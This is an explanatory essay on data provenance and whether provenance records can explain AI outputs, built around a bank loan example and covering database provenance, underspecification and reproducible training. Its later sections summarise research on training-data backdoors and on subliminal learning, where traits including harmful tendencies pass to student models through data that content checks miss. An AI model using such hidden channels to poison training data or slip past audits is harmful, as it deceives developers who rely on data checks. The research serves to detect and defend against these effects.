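# Data Provenance and the Explanation of AI Outputs

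## What do data provenance and semantic context record, and what counts as an explanation?

Data provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who has held it, what rights attach to it, and what people and programs have done to it. Scientists and database engineers have long kept such records, mostly to find errors and to let others repeat their work. These records now matter for AI too, because a trained model depends on data both when it learns from past examples and when it receives a new case, and a fault in either set of data can spoil the result. According to the Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, an industry group called the Data & Trust Alliance developed the first cross-industry specification for data provenance, which is now under review at the standards body OASIS Open.

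Many of the people who keep these records now also expect them to explain an AI system's outputs. Whether the records can do so depends on what they contain and on what counts as an explanation.

### A refused loan and its records

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan based on a trained model's output, and has kept every table, transformation and definition behind that output. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, built a simulated lender of this kind, which records each step of its decisions. It takes an application form, a credit history from a credit agency, and a score from FICO, a company that rates borrowers. Software turns these into a row of numbers, called features. A model trained on past loans converts the row into a probability of charge-off, the lender's term for a loan that the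 borrower is unlikely to repay. The system automatically refuses applications above 50 per cent and approves those below 20 per cent, and a loan officer decides the cases in between. Suppose the bank in our example works the same way, and the applicant's probability is above 50 per cent, so no officer reviews the application.

Data lineage is the record of how a piece of data moved and changed on its way to an output. In the simulated lender's trace for one applicant, an annual income of 90,000 becomes roughly 4.954, its base-10 logarithm, a FICO range of 700 to 704 becomes 702, and "10+ years" in a job becomes 10. Data provenance includes lineage and also covers origin, custody and rights. For example, it records which agency supplied the credit history and that the history dates from 28 June 2019, five days before the model ran. Usage varies, and NNLM's *Data Provenance*, a glossary entry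 from the Network of the National Library of Medicine in the United States, gives "data lineage" as another name for provenance. The narrower sense of lineage is worth keeping because a firm can know every transformation made in-house without knowing how a supplier obtained the data.

Semantic context is the recorded meaning of data: definitions, units, relations between terms, owners, and the dates for which a definition holds. The same applicant's trace contains a feature labelled "dti" with the value 10.55, which a lender will read as a ratio of debt to income. The lender cannot tell from the number alone whether it is a percentage, whether the income is before tax, or whether rent counts as debt. A dated glossary entry with a named owner would settle these questions. "Charge-off" also needs an entry, because its definition determines what the model learned to predict.

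PROV is a common data model for recording provenance, published in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic elements of a record. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects. An activity is a process that takes time and uses, changes or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. At the bank, the application, the feature row and the trained model are entities; the run that scored the application is an activity; and the applicant, the credit agency and the computer acting on the bank's behalf are agents. Relations link these elements. The run *used* the features, the score *was generated by* the run, and the features *were derived from* the three inputs. Following these links back from the refusal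 leads to its sources and the parties responsible for them.

W3C's PROV standard distinguishes derivation from use. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint, but nobody would normally call the picture a derivation of it. Use is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, because the first thing must also have influenced the second. The standard does not specify how to establish that influence, and it does not settle disputes. The manual for prov, a software library for working with the model, notes that two people can make conflicting assertions about the same thing and that both are valid PROV. A provenance record is therefore a set of assertions in a standard format, and its accuracy depends on whoever or whatever wrote it.

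In practice different teams keep different records with different tools. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain that would run from source data through retrieval, inference, decision and action to feedback. Short of such a chain, the records around a single output are more likely to be a collection like this:

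| Record | What it holds | Question it answers | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset documentation | Who collected a dataset, how, for what purpose, and its known gaps | What did the model learn from? | The past loans, with the years and kinds of borrower they cover |
| Pipeline lineage | Each table, transformation, software version and run | How did this input reach the model in this form? | The path from an income of 90,000 to 4.954 |
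| Retrieval log | The documents that a system fetched and gave to a language model before it answered | What text did the model have in front of it? | Needed only if a language model drafts the refusal letter |
| Content credentials | A signed statement attached to a file about who or what made it and how it changed | Where did this file come from, and has anyone altered it? | The origin of the letter itself |

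### Three questions in one "why"

An applicant who asks the bank why it refused may want to know any of three things.

The bank is well placed to explain where the data came from. If the credit agency sent the history of another person with the same name, the bank can trace the mistake through its records without knowing how the model works. Huynh and colleagues identified thirteen categories of question that people might ask a lender, and their simulated lender can answer eight of them from its records. The eight include where a piece of data originated, whether it was up to date, and whether a human took part in the decision.

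A provenance record shows which data went into the model, but not which data changed the output, since an input can make no difference. Huynh and colleagues' records capture what they call "syntactic usage", meaning that the lender passed certain data to the pipeline, which may or may not have relied on it. To test whether an item affected the result, someone has to change or remove it and see whether the result changes, or calculate its contribution from the model itself.

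The same question arises about the examples from which the model learned. In *ProvQML*, Akinwale and Lee (2026) imagine a bank analyst called Tom whose manager suspects that loan approvals have favoured one racial group. Tom's model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of trained model, and he can see all six of its weights. The weight on race is about −0.41, the smallest of the six in size, while the weight on occupation is −24.18. Tom cannot tell from these weights where the disparity came from. Akinwale and Lee therefore designed a database system that keeps much more detailed provenance than most organisations do. At every step of training, it records the prediction for each past customer and how much that customer's row raised or lowered each weight.

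Then there is the computation that led from the data to the output. For a model like Tom's the answer fits on one line. Multiply each feature value *x* by its weight *w*, add up the products, and convert the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Anyone who has the weights could work through a single application on paper. A deep neural network also does only arithmetic, but it sends the inputs through many layers of interacting sums, so a reader cannot pick out a reason from the weights in the same way.

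Tom has the whole formula but still cannot say why his model favours one group, because his question is about the training data. The refused applicant has a full account of the data but no account of the computation. A good answer to one question can therefore leave another unanswered.

### What makes an explanation faithful

Some definitions of explanation are broad enough to include all three. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a statement of details or reasons that helps the recipient understand a decision, or some aspect of how it came about, and act on it where necessary. Those aspects include the data behind the decision and who was responsible for it. "We used a credit history from this agency, dated 28 June" is therefore an explanation, and it may be the most useful one for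 an applicant whose records could be confused with those of someone with the same name.

Kalo and Guha (2025), in *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, distinguish feature-based from trace-based explanations. Feature-based explanations identify the inputs that had an important influence on a model's output. Trace-based explanations describe how a whole system arrived at a result, including which data it used and how that data was prepared, so provenance is a natural source of information for them. Kalo and Guha also describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation corresponds to the thing it explains.

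An explanation of an output is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output. Suppose the bank's letter cites a short credit history, but the model's figure depended on the applicant's postcode. The explanation is unfaithful, even if the applicant's credit history is short and the reason sounds plausible. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) points out that the reasons a lender gives for a denial can differ from the model's actual computations, because someone may construct the reasons afterwards.

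*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* gives a borderline case in which a lender tells an applicant that the model predicted default for all 594 other past applicants whose credit files had an average age below 48 months. Such a statement can be true, but the paper classes it as a summary rather than an explanation because it describes a pattern in the model's predictions without reproducing the model.

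Much of the disagreement about provenance is over what counts as "the thing it explains." A sentence drawn from the bank's records, such as "These three inputs went in, this version of the model ran, and no officer reviewed the result," can be entirely faithful to the pipeline. It doesn't explain the model's prediction, but an applicant who asked why the model made that prediction could easily mistake this true sentence for the reasons behind it.

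### The claim in its strong and modest forms

The strongest version of the claim comes from firms that sell data management. In *Explainable AI starts with your data, not your model*, an article for VaultSpeed, a company that automates the building of data warehouses, De Keuster calls model-level explainability "theater" when an AI system draws on data with no lineage or history, because it explains how the model reached a conclusion from data that nobody had reason to trust. In the article's example, a system reports a 12 per cent rise in customers leaving, and an analyst traces the figure back through the warehouse to the original sales, billing and support records. De Keuster calls this trail "explainable AI in practice". Logicalis (2026), an IT services firm, makes a similar but milder claim that tracking provenance and lineage is part of keeping automated decisions explainable and auditable.

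These are sales arguments, but they have some merit. An exact account of how a model processed the wrong person's credit history would do the applicant little good. However, the example of a rise in departing customers suits the argument, because that rise is calculated from customer records, and a trail through those records and their transformations explains most of it. A predicted default is not calculated directly from the bank's tables in this way. De Keuster also cites with approval a principle from NIST, the US standards institute, that explanations must accurately reflect the system's actual process. A trail that stops where the data enters a trained model does not meet this requirement, known as faithfulness.

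Researchers mostly make the weaker claim that provenance complements study of the model itself. Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Provenance documentation to enable explainable and trustworthy AI*, reviewed the literature and concluded that provenance is "one of the means" to explainability, alongside methods that probe the model. They argue that after-the-fact explanations are not enough alone because such explanations lack context about the data and the workflow. They also concede that documentation cannot immediately determine the cause of a bias or an error, and only helps people trace the components until they find a likely one. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, likewise present records of data flow as a complement to work on the algorithm. Their main interest is accountability, meaning who must answer for a decision and to whom, which may not require looking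 inside the model at all. Akinwale and Lee go further and call provenance necessary for explaining machine learning.

"Necessary" is too strong for some purposes. Given the weights and the feature row, an engineer could state exactly how Tom's model reached a particular probability without knowing who supplied any of the numbers, but could not tell whether the numbers were true of the applicant or why training had produced those weights. The modest claim looks right for an explanation that covers the decision as well as the arithmetic.

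The view opposing the strong claim is that such records, even when complete, leave the model a black box. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of provenance in large language models, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) observe that training transfers knowledge from the data into the model's parameters, which do not link back to the data by default. Some of the clearest statements of the problem come from people who build provenance systems. King's College London's website for the loan demonstrator, *Provenance-based Explanations for Automated Decisions*, credits PROV with the capability to explain "complex decision pipelines and their outcomes". But in their paper on the same demonstrator, Huynh and colleagues write that the machine-learning algorithm "remains a black-box".

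Their trace for applicant 48 shows the gap. The model estimated a 35.4 per cent probability of charge-off and recommended approval, but the case went to a loan officer, who refused it. The trace lists everything the officer consulted and the policy that applied, but not the reason for overruling the recommendation. For the model, it records the machine, the programming language version, the input features and the output probability. It also records the start and end times of the scoring run, six milliseconds apart, but nothing that happened between them.

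## When does a provenance record explain an output completely?

A provenance record can completely explain a refusal that came from a readable rule. Suppose the bank drops its trained model and refuses any customer who has a missed payment on file. It keeps one table of customers and another of missed payments. A database query joins the tables, pairing each customer's row with every missed-payment row that has the same customer number. The query then lists each number that appears in at least one pair, and the bank refuses everyone on the list. The applicant has one row in the customer table, *c*, and two in the missed-payment table, *m1* and *m2*.

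### Why-, where- and how-provenance

Database researchers have defined several exact ways to relate a row in a query's result to the source data. In *Why and Where*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) distinguished why-provenance, the source data that influenced the existence of a result, from where-provenance, the places in the source data that the result's values came from. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) added how-provenance, which also describes how the query combined the source data.

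*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains why-provenance in terms of witnesses. A witness is a set of source rows that is enough to put a given line in the result. The applicant's refusal has two, {*c*, *m1*} and {*c*, *m2*}, because either missed payment is enough. An older method lists all the contributing rows, here *c*, *m1* and *m2*, so it does not show that the bank needed only one of the missed payments.

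The difference is easier to see beside a more lenient rule, under which the bank refuses only customers who missed one payment and later missed another. The same three rows contribute under both rules:

| Record | Refuse after any missed payment | Refuse only after two |
|---|---|---|
| List of contributing rows | *c*, *m1*, *m2* | *c*, *m1*, *m2* |
| Why-provenance | {*c*, *m1*} and {*c*, *m2*} | {*c*, *m1*, *m2*} |
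| How-provenance | *c*·*m1* + *c*·*m2* | *c*·*m1*·*m2* |
| Where-provenance of the customer number | The number field in *c* | The number field in *c* |

If *m1* is a clerical error, correcting it would get the applicant off the list under the lenient rule but not under the bank's actual rule. The contributing rows are the same under both rules, so the applicant could not tell from them whether the error was worth disputing.

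Where-provenance does not help with this question either. The query copied the customer number from *c*, so the where-provenance includes neither missed payment, although the bank would not have refused the applicant without them. Where-provenance is useful for finding the source of a wrong number or a misspelt name.

### Working through the polynomial

The how-provenance in the table is a polynomial, and the query's own steps determine its form. Joining rows multiplies their variables, so the two pairs become *c*·*m1* and *c*·*m2*. Both pairs have the same customer number, and they merge into one line when the query reduces the pairs to a list of numbers. Merging adds the terms:

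*c*·*m1* + *c*·*m2*

To find out what would happen without a row, set its variable to 0 and leave the others at 1:

- With every row in place, the value is 1·1 + 1·1 = 2, and the bank has two separate grounds for refusal.
- With *m1* at 0, the value is 1·0 + 1·1 = 1, and the refusal stands.
- With *m1* and *m2* both at 0, the value is 0, and the refusal falls.

Evaluating the polynomial gives these answers without running the query again. Green and colleagues proved that, for queries built from operations such as joins, unions and selections, the result is the same as running the query on the altered data. In a talk the same year, Green and colleagues listed propagating deletions and conditions on which data to trust among their reasons for studying provenance.

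The same polynomial can be used for uncertain data if multiplication stands for "and" and addition for "or". Suppose the bank is sure of *c*, but gives *m1* a 60 per cent chance of being genuine and *m2* a 50 per cent chance, independently of each other. The refusal has a sound basis if at least one of the two is genuine, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 per cent.

Exponents and coefficients add further detail. Green and colleagues give an example in which two results depend on the same rows, *r* and *s*, but have different polynomials, 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*. The first means that the query can reach the result in three ways, two using *r* twice and one using *r* and *s* together. If the bank stops trusting *s*, the first result remains and the second disappears.

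Software for this already exists. Documentation on PGXN, a site that distributes PostgreSQL extensions, describes one function that returns the witnesses for a result and another that returns its polynomial.

### Why the explanation is complete

The polynomial, the rows and the query are together enough to answer all three questions an applicant might mean by "why". The variables identify the source rows, setting variables to 0 shows which rows mattered, and the sums and products show how the query combined them. Every operation has a fixed meaning that a bank employee could put into words, such as "match the customer numbers" or "list each number once". The variables stand for things the applicant can recognise and dispute. The explanation is faithful because it comes from the query that produced the refusal.

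The explanation is complete only for this rule and these rows. It does not cover the bank's reasons for adopting the rule or whether the applicant really missed the payments.

The way an engineer writes a query can also affect the provenance of its output. Cheney and colleagues compare a query that copies a table with one that first joins the table to itself unnecessarily. Both always return the same rows, but the how-provenance of one output row is *t* for the plain query and *t*² + *t*·*t′* for the other. The extra row *t′* took part in the computation, but removing it would not affect that output row. A bank can leave out such rows by reporting only minimal witnesses, which are sets of input rows from which none can be removed without losing the result. Minimal witnesses are the same for all equivalent queries, so the applicant's explanation would not change if an engineer rewrote the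 query in an equivalent form.

Approvals are harder to explain this way. Under the bank's rule, a customer gets a loan because they have no missed payments, and the original polynomials have no variable for a row that doesn't exist. Later researchers extended the method to negation by adding paired variables for the presence and absence of a fact, which also lets them explain why an expected result is missing.

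### Loan explanations from PROV records

Huynh and colleagues built a simulated lender that combines readable rules with a trained model, as real lending systems often do. It shows how far explanations from provenance can go in such a system. They worked for three months with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, to find questions that people might ask about a loan decision. They linked each category of question to duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, and drafted sample answers. From these they worked out what the lender would have to record.

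Huynh and colleagues judged the full PROV record too detailed to serve as an explanation, so they wrote a template for each supported category. Each template contains a text with gaps and a query that extracts the relevant part of the record. When the applicant asks, software fills the gaps and turns the result into sentences.

A loan applicant can ask whether the lender reached its decision solely by automated means. In one sample answer, the lender replies that a credit officer considered the automated recommendation along with the application, credit reference and FICO score. This answer helps establish whether the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions apply. The provenance record can fully support it because the officer's review is a recorded event. The record cannot show whether the review was meaningful, and Huynh and colleagues leave open how to determine how much the officer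 added to the recommendation.

Their demonstrator leaves out five of the thirteen categories of questions. Three concern fairness or bias, for which the researchers found no agreed definitions. The other two concern how people chose and monitored the system, and answering them would require records of human work outside the software. None of the thirteen covers why the model gave a particular applicant a particular probability. The closest question is "Was I rejected due to my gender?", which belongs to one of the omitted fairness categories.

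In an automatic refusal, the 50 per cent cut-off is as easy to explain as the missed-payment rule, but the record does not explain where the probability came from. According to Huynh and colleagues, the regulator's guidance cites their method as an example of how to explain how data is processed before it reaches the black box. They had not yet tested whether applicants understood or accepted the explanations. King's College London has since added a credit card application and a school scenario to the online demonstrator.

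Missier and Torlone (2024) give the general reason for this limit in *From why-provenance to why+provenance*. Why-provenance and how-provenance rely on the precise meaning of each query operation. Arbitrary software has no such agreed meaning, so a record of it can usually show only that one dataset came from another.

The difficulty can arise even before anyone trains the final model. Missier and Torlone discuss ActiveClean, a method that repeatedly selects the faulty training examples whose correction should most improve the model, has someone correct them, and retrains the model. A PROV record can hold every example before and after correction. Explaining why the method picked a particular example is much harder, because the choice depends on the state of the model at that moment. Missier and Torlone conclude that such software would have to help produce its own provenance, because observing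 it from outside is not enough.

### Recording every calculation

Huynh and colleagues suggest that software libraries could record the scoring run in more detail to help explain it. Zhang, Zhou and Ujcich (2024), in *Provenance-Enabled Explainable AI*, do this for several kinds of small model. As a model runs, their system, PXAI, builds a graph of every input, parameter, intermediate value and output, and the operations that connect them. A user can follow the graph backwards from an output to everything that went into it, or forwards from an input to everything it affected.

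The graph makes existing explanation methods faster. One of these, individual conditional expectation, changes one input at a time and runs the model again to see how the output changes. PXAI recalculates only the values that depend on the changed input and feed into the output. On a model that classifies documents by topic, this made the method about 100,000 times faster.

PXAI also makes large graphs smaller by removing connections that matter little. It measures a connection's contribution, Con(*e*), as the difference between the output with connection *e* in place and the output without it. The derivative, Der(*e*), measures how quickly the output changes when the value passing into the connection changes slightly. PXAI combines the two into a score:

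importance(*e*) = α·|Con(*e*)| + β·|Der(*e*)|

The user chooses the weights α and β. PXAI removes the least important connections in batches and stops before the outputs or their derivatives differ from the originals by more than a set tolerance.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on a neural network that uses 46 financial features to rate people's credit as good, standard or poor. One person rated poor had nine loans, seven bank accounts and payments 37 days overdue. After PXAI removed half the connections, five of the six most influential features were still in the top six, and the first three were unchanged. The tolerance in this test was 0.1, which would be too loose for some decisions. At the simulated lender, an error of that size could raise a probability from 45 per cent to 55 per cent, so that a case that should go to a loan officer would be refused automatically.

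In another test, the provenance graph helped to trace a mistake to a specific fault that a person could understand and fix. A model that answers questions about pictures had labelled a church as a barn. It worked from named quantities, including scores for how similar two words are, and combined them using four written rules. Zhang and colleagues traced the answers "barn" and "church" and found that "cross" had a similarity of 0.301 with "barn" but only 0.097 with "church". Raising the score for "church" and "cross" made the correct answer more likely.

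The graph can also show what would happen without a particular training data point, at least for a simple method such as *k*-means clustering, which groups data points around averages. When Zhang and colleagues deleted a point, PXAI followed the effects through the recorded steps and updated the clusters without approximation. With 100 clusters, this was 35 times faster than recomputing them from scratch.

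PXAI had much less effect on neural networks. Zhang and colleagues tested networks with two to ten layers, each containing 1,024 neurons, the simple units that add up weighted inputs. Explanations from the full graph took about as long as those from the original network. Removing connections made them at most four times faster, not counting the time spent choosing which to remove. Little could be skipped because each neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Tracing an output backwards therefore leads to almost everything in the network and does little to show which inputs mattered.

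The number of steps is another obstacle. Passing values between two layers of 1,024 neurons takes 1,048,576 multiplications for a single applicant, and large language models have billions of parameters. PXAI keeps its graph in memory and does not use the parallel processing that large models rely on. Zhang and colleagues expect better storage and parallel computing to help with scale. They say they aim to make existing explanation methods more efficient, not to invent a new one.

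Faster hardware would not make the trace readable. Multiplication and addition are defined as exactly as a database join, but the numbers inside a neural network have no predefined meanings. In the bank's polynomial, *m1* stands for a payment the applicant missed, but a value in the sixth layer of a network is a weighted sum of values from the fifth, which are themselves built from weighted sums. An auditor could check every multiplication behind a refusal and still not know what any of those values represented, or why they should count against the applicant.

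## Why does knowing the data not settle how a model reasons?

The same training data can usually produce many different models, and two of those models can give the same answer for different reasons. Their data records would be identical, so nobody could tell from the records which reason applied.

### Two rules that fit the same table

Suppose the bank trains a new model on past loans, using only each borrower's income and district. In the training table, everyone with an income under 25,000 lives in district X and defaulted. Everyone else lives in another district and repaid. So the rules "refuse anyone with an income under 25,000" and "refuse anyone from district X" both fit every row.

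An applicant with an income of 22,000 then applies from district X, and the model outputs a refusal. The bank can fully trace the application, the training table and every transformation, but these records would be the same whichever rule the model had learned. The applicant has good reason to ask which rule it was, because a pay rise would help under one and only a change of address would help under the other.

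| New applicant | "Refuse low income" | "Refuse district X" |
|---|---|---|
| Income 22,000, district X | Refuse | Refuse |
| Income 22,000, district Y | Refuse | Approve |
| Income 60,000, district X | Approve | Refuse |

An applicant from district Y with the same income would show which of the two rules the model uses. The training table has no such applicant, so the bank has to run a test case through the model. The table is still useful, because an analyst could see from it that low income and district X always occur together, and would know to run this test.

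A little arithmetic shows what decides between the rules. Let *L* be 1 for an applicant with a low income and 0 for anyone else, and let *X* be 1 for an applicant from district X and 0 for anyone else. The model computes

score = *a*·*L* + *b*·*X*

and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. Training adjusts the weights *a* and *b* until borrowers who defaulted score 1 and borrowers who repaid score 0. Since *L* and *X* are equal in every row, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the table perfectly.

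The usual training method, gradient descent, starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. The size of each change depends on the model's errors and on the input that the weight multiplies. Here the two inputs are always equal, so every step changes *a* and *b* by the same amount, and the gap between them stays as it was at the start:

- If *a* starts at 0.3 and *b* at −0.3, training ends with 0.8 and 0.2. The applicant from district Y scores 0.8 and the bank refuses the loan, as it would under "refuse low income".
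- If *a* starts at −0.3 and *b* at 0.3, training ends with 0.2 and 0.8. The applicant from district Y scores 0.2 and gets the loan, as under "refuse district X".

The applicant from district X scores 1 either way. What settled the reason for that refusal was a random choice before training began.

### Underspecification and predictive multiplicity

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe this problem in general form in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the developers kept out of training.

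One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* for which people stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of about β − 1/*D*, so the early data determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days, so both versions fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, about 30 per cent of the population would be infectious in the first version and about 5 per cent in the second.

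D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs the average fell to 19.7 per cent, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. They also found that the accuracy of models that detect diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

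D'Amour and colleagues' language experiment bears more directly on how a model reasons. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then adapted each model 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated a sentence about a profession, such as "a doctor is walking", as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some models but only 0.3 in others. The standard test did not reveal that some models relied on gender much more than others.

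McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found a wider spread. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and every version scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where neither sentence follows from the other, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

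*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment most like the bank's table. Small language models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model can do this by finding the main verb phrase, as English grammar requires, or by using a shortcut based on word order, such as moving the first auxiliary verb. Every question in the training data fits both rules. The rules give different answers for a statement such as "My unicorn that can fly does move", where the shortcut moves "can" instead of "does". Zhao and colleagues trained 80 six-layer models that differed only in their seed. When tested on statements that separate the two rules, most models scored 100 per cent and some scored 0.

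The data did affect how likely a model was to learn each rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), which studied the same task, found that sentences with a clause embedded in the middle push models towards the grammatical rule, and that models trained without such sentences consistently use shortcuts instead. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that a larger share of these sentences made the grammatical rule more likely, but even the highest share did not rule out the shortcut. Developers with good data records could therefore estimate which rule a model would probably learn, but they would have to test the model to find out which it had learned.

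Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for the same person, as the bank's two possible models do for the applicant from district Y. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that someone who was refused a loan by one model may fairly object if an equally accurate model would have approved it. The paper calls this difficulty a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase taken from earlier work.

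In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) measured how often models disagree, using records from prisons in Catalonia, where staff use software to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. They built 78 simple scoring models of similar accuracy and tested them on people released in 2019. On average, two models agreed about 91 per cent of people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent. The disagreements were mostly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

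This is less conflict than earlier studies reported. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have helped, since every model had to have similar error rates across groups and could never lower a score because of an adverse factor. The models still gave very different weights to the same facts about a prisoner. Agreement between models offers some reassurance about a prediction, but two models that both rate a person as likely to reoffend may do so because of different parts of that person's file. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces. This is a reasonable way to handle conflicting predictions, but it doesn't establish which model has the right reasons.

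### What an exact rerun proves

Someone who trusts provenance could reasonably reply that the bank could also record the random seed, the code and the order of the training examples. The bank could then retrain the model and get exactly the same weights, so the record would determine the model's reasons as well as its outputs.

*Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) describes a model that learns to allocate an investment portfolio. Repeated training with the same settings, seed and device produced models whose excess returns on test data ranged from −83.1 to +306.7 per cent. They differed because the graphics processor did its arithmetic in a different order from run to run. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order can change the total. If a computer kept only three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 would round to 1,000, and so would adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first would give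 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Training involves a huge number of these sums, and a tiny difference early on can alter the rest of the training.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made the training of a language model with 1.61 billion parameters exactly reproducible. They fixed the order of every sum and of all the training text, and they made different kinds of hardware produce the same random numbers. They also published the data, the code and a copy of the model from every hundredth step of training. Anyone can rerun a step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches bit for bit. One such computer could not feasibly rerun all of the training, so Donaghy and colleagues rely on many volunteers to check different steps.

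If every step passed, the checks would prove that the model came from the declared data by the declared procedure, with nothing added. This matters because a few extra examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a user enters a particular trigger. Most provenance records cannot provide this proof.

However, each time the bank repeats the training, it gets the same model, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and refuses the applicant again. The reason for the refusal is easy to see in those two weights because one multiplies income and the other multiplies district. Donaghy and colleagues' model has 1.61 billion weights, and hardly any of them correspond to something a person could name. The complete record determines how that model reaches its outputs, but someone still has to work out how, just as someone has to work out whether White can force a win from a given chess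 position even though the rules determine the answer.

A rerun is more informative if the bank changes something first. It could retrain the model without certain past loans to see whether they had mattered, an effect that influence functions estimate without retraining. It could also change the applicant's district to Y and run the finished model again, which would distinguish between the two rules without requiring any training records.

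### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An analyst could at least see from the bank's table that two rules were possible. Researchers have since found cases where someone could read every training example and have no reason to suspect what the model would learn.

Cloud and colleagues reported one of these in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the experiment. Cloud's team told one language model, the teacher, that owls were its favourite animal, then had it write training data such as sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and used the rest to fine-tune, or further train on a small, specialised dataset, a second copy of the same model that had not been told this. When asked for its favourite animal, this second model, the student, chose owls 48 percentage points more often than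 before. Teachers that tended to give harmful answers also passed on that tendency through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary prose. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. Another model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. Student models trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than those trained on paraphrases by the same model without the instruction. In a further test, the sentences attacked dolphins, for example by calling them "vicious bullies", and the preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

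Provenance was therefore a better guide than content to what the student would learn. Someone who read only the hostile sentences would expect the student to learn a dislike of dolphins, if anything, but someone who also knew which model wrote them and under what instruction would have reason to be suspicious. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking provenance and testing the model that wrote the data may work where content checks fail. The record would have to include the instruction as well as the model's name, because GPT-4.1 nano wrote both sets of paraphrases and only the instruction distinguished them.

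A provenance record might also have to go back a long way. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls, then used its number sequences to train a fresh copy of the original model. They used that copy's numbers to train another fresh copy, and so on for ten generations. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, but owls appeared in 55.6 per cent of the first generation's answers to questions about animals and 21.1 per cent of the tenth's. A developer who used the tenth model's numbers would have to follow the record back through ten sets of plain numbers to find any text about owls. Testing the tenth model might also fail to reveal the preference. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's standard opening instructions, it stopped mentioning owls, although measurements of its internal activity still showed traces of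 the preference.

The data contains the signal in a form that people would not recognise. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher model used each number, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. These random sequences still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia, a family of small models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo, another family. So whether a pattern in the numbers matters depends on the model that learns from them.

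The effect is strongest between copies of the same model. Cloud and colleagues' results suggested that it might need a shared starting point, but Tang and colleagues found that it can occur without one, though much more weakly. Among Pythia students whose preference rose above that of every comparison student, the typical rise was 35.3 points when teacher and student came from the same model, and 0.8 points when the two had different starting weights and saw their original training data in a different order.

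Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, and it largely vanished when they changed the model's opening instructions. Tang and colleagues did see it when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. It may therefore be a minor risk in many real systems, but even a fragile effect shows that we can't reliably predict what a model will learn from a dataset by inspecting its text. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) also expect standard data audits to miss the signal. They have had some success detecting it by calculating how the data would change a model's weights, which requires the model as well as the data.

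### Broad effects from narrow data

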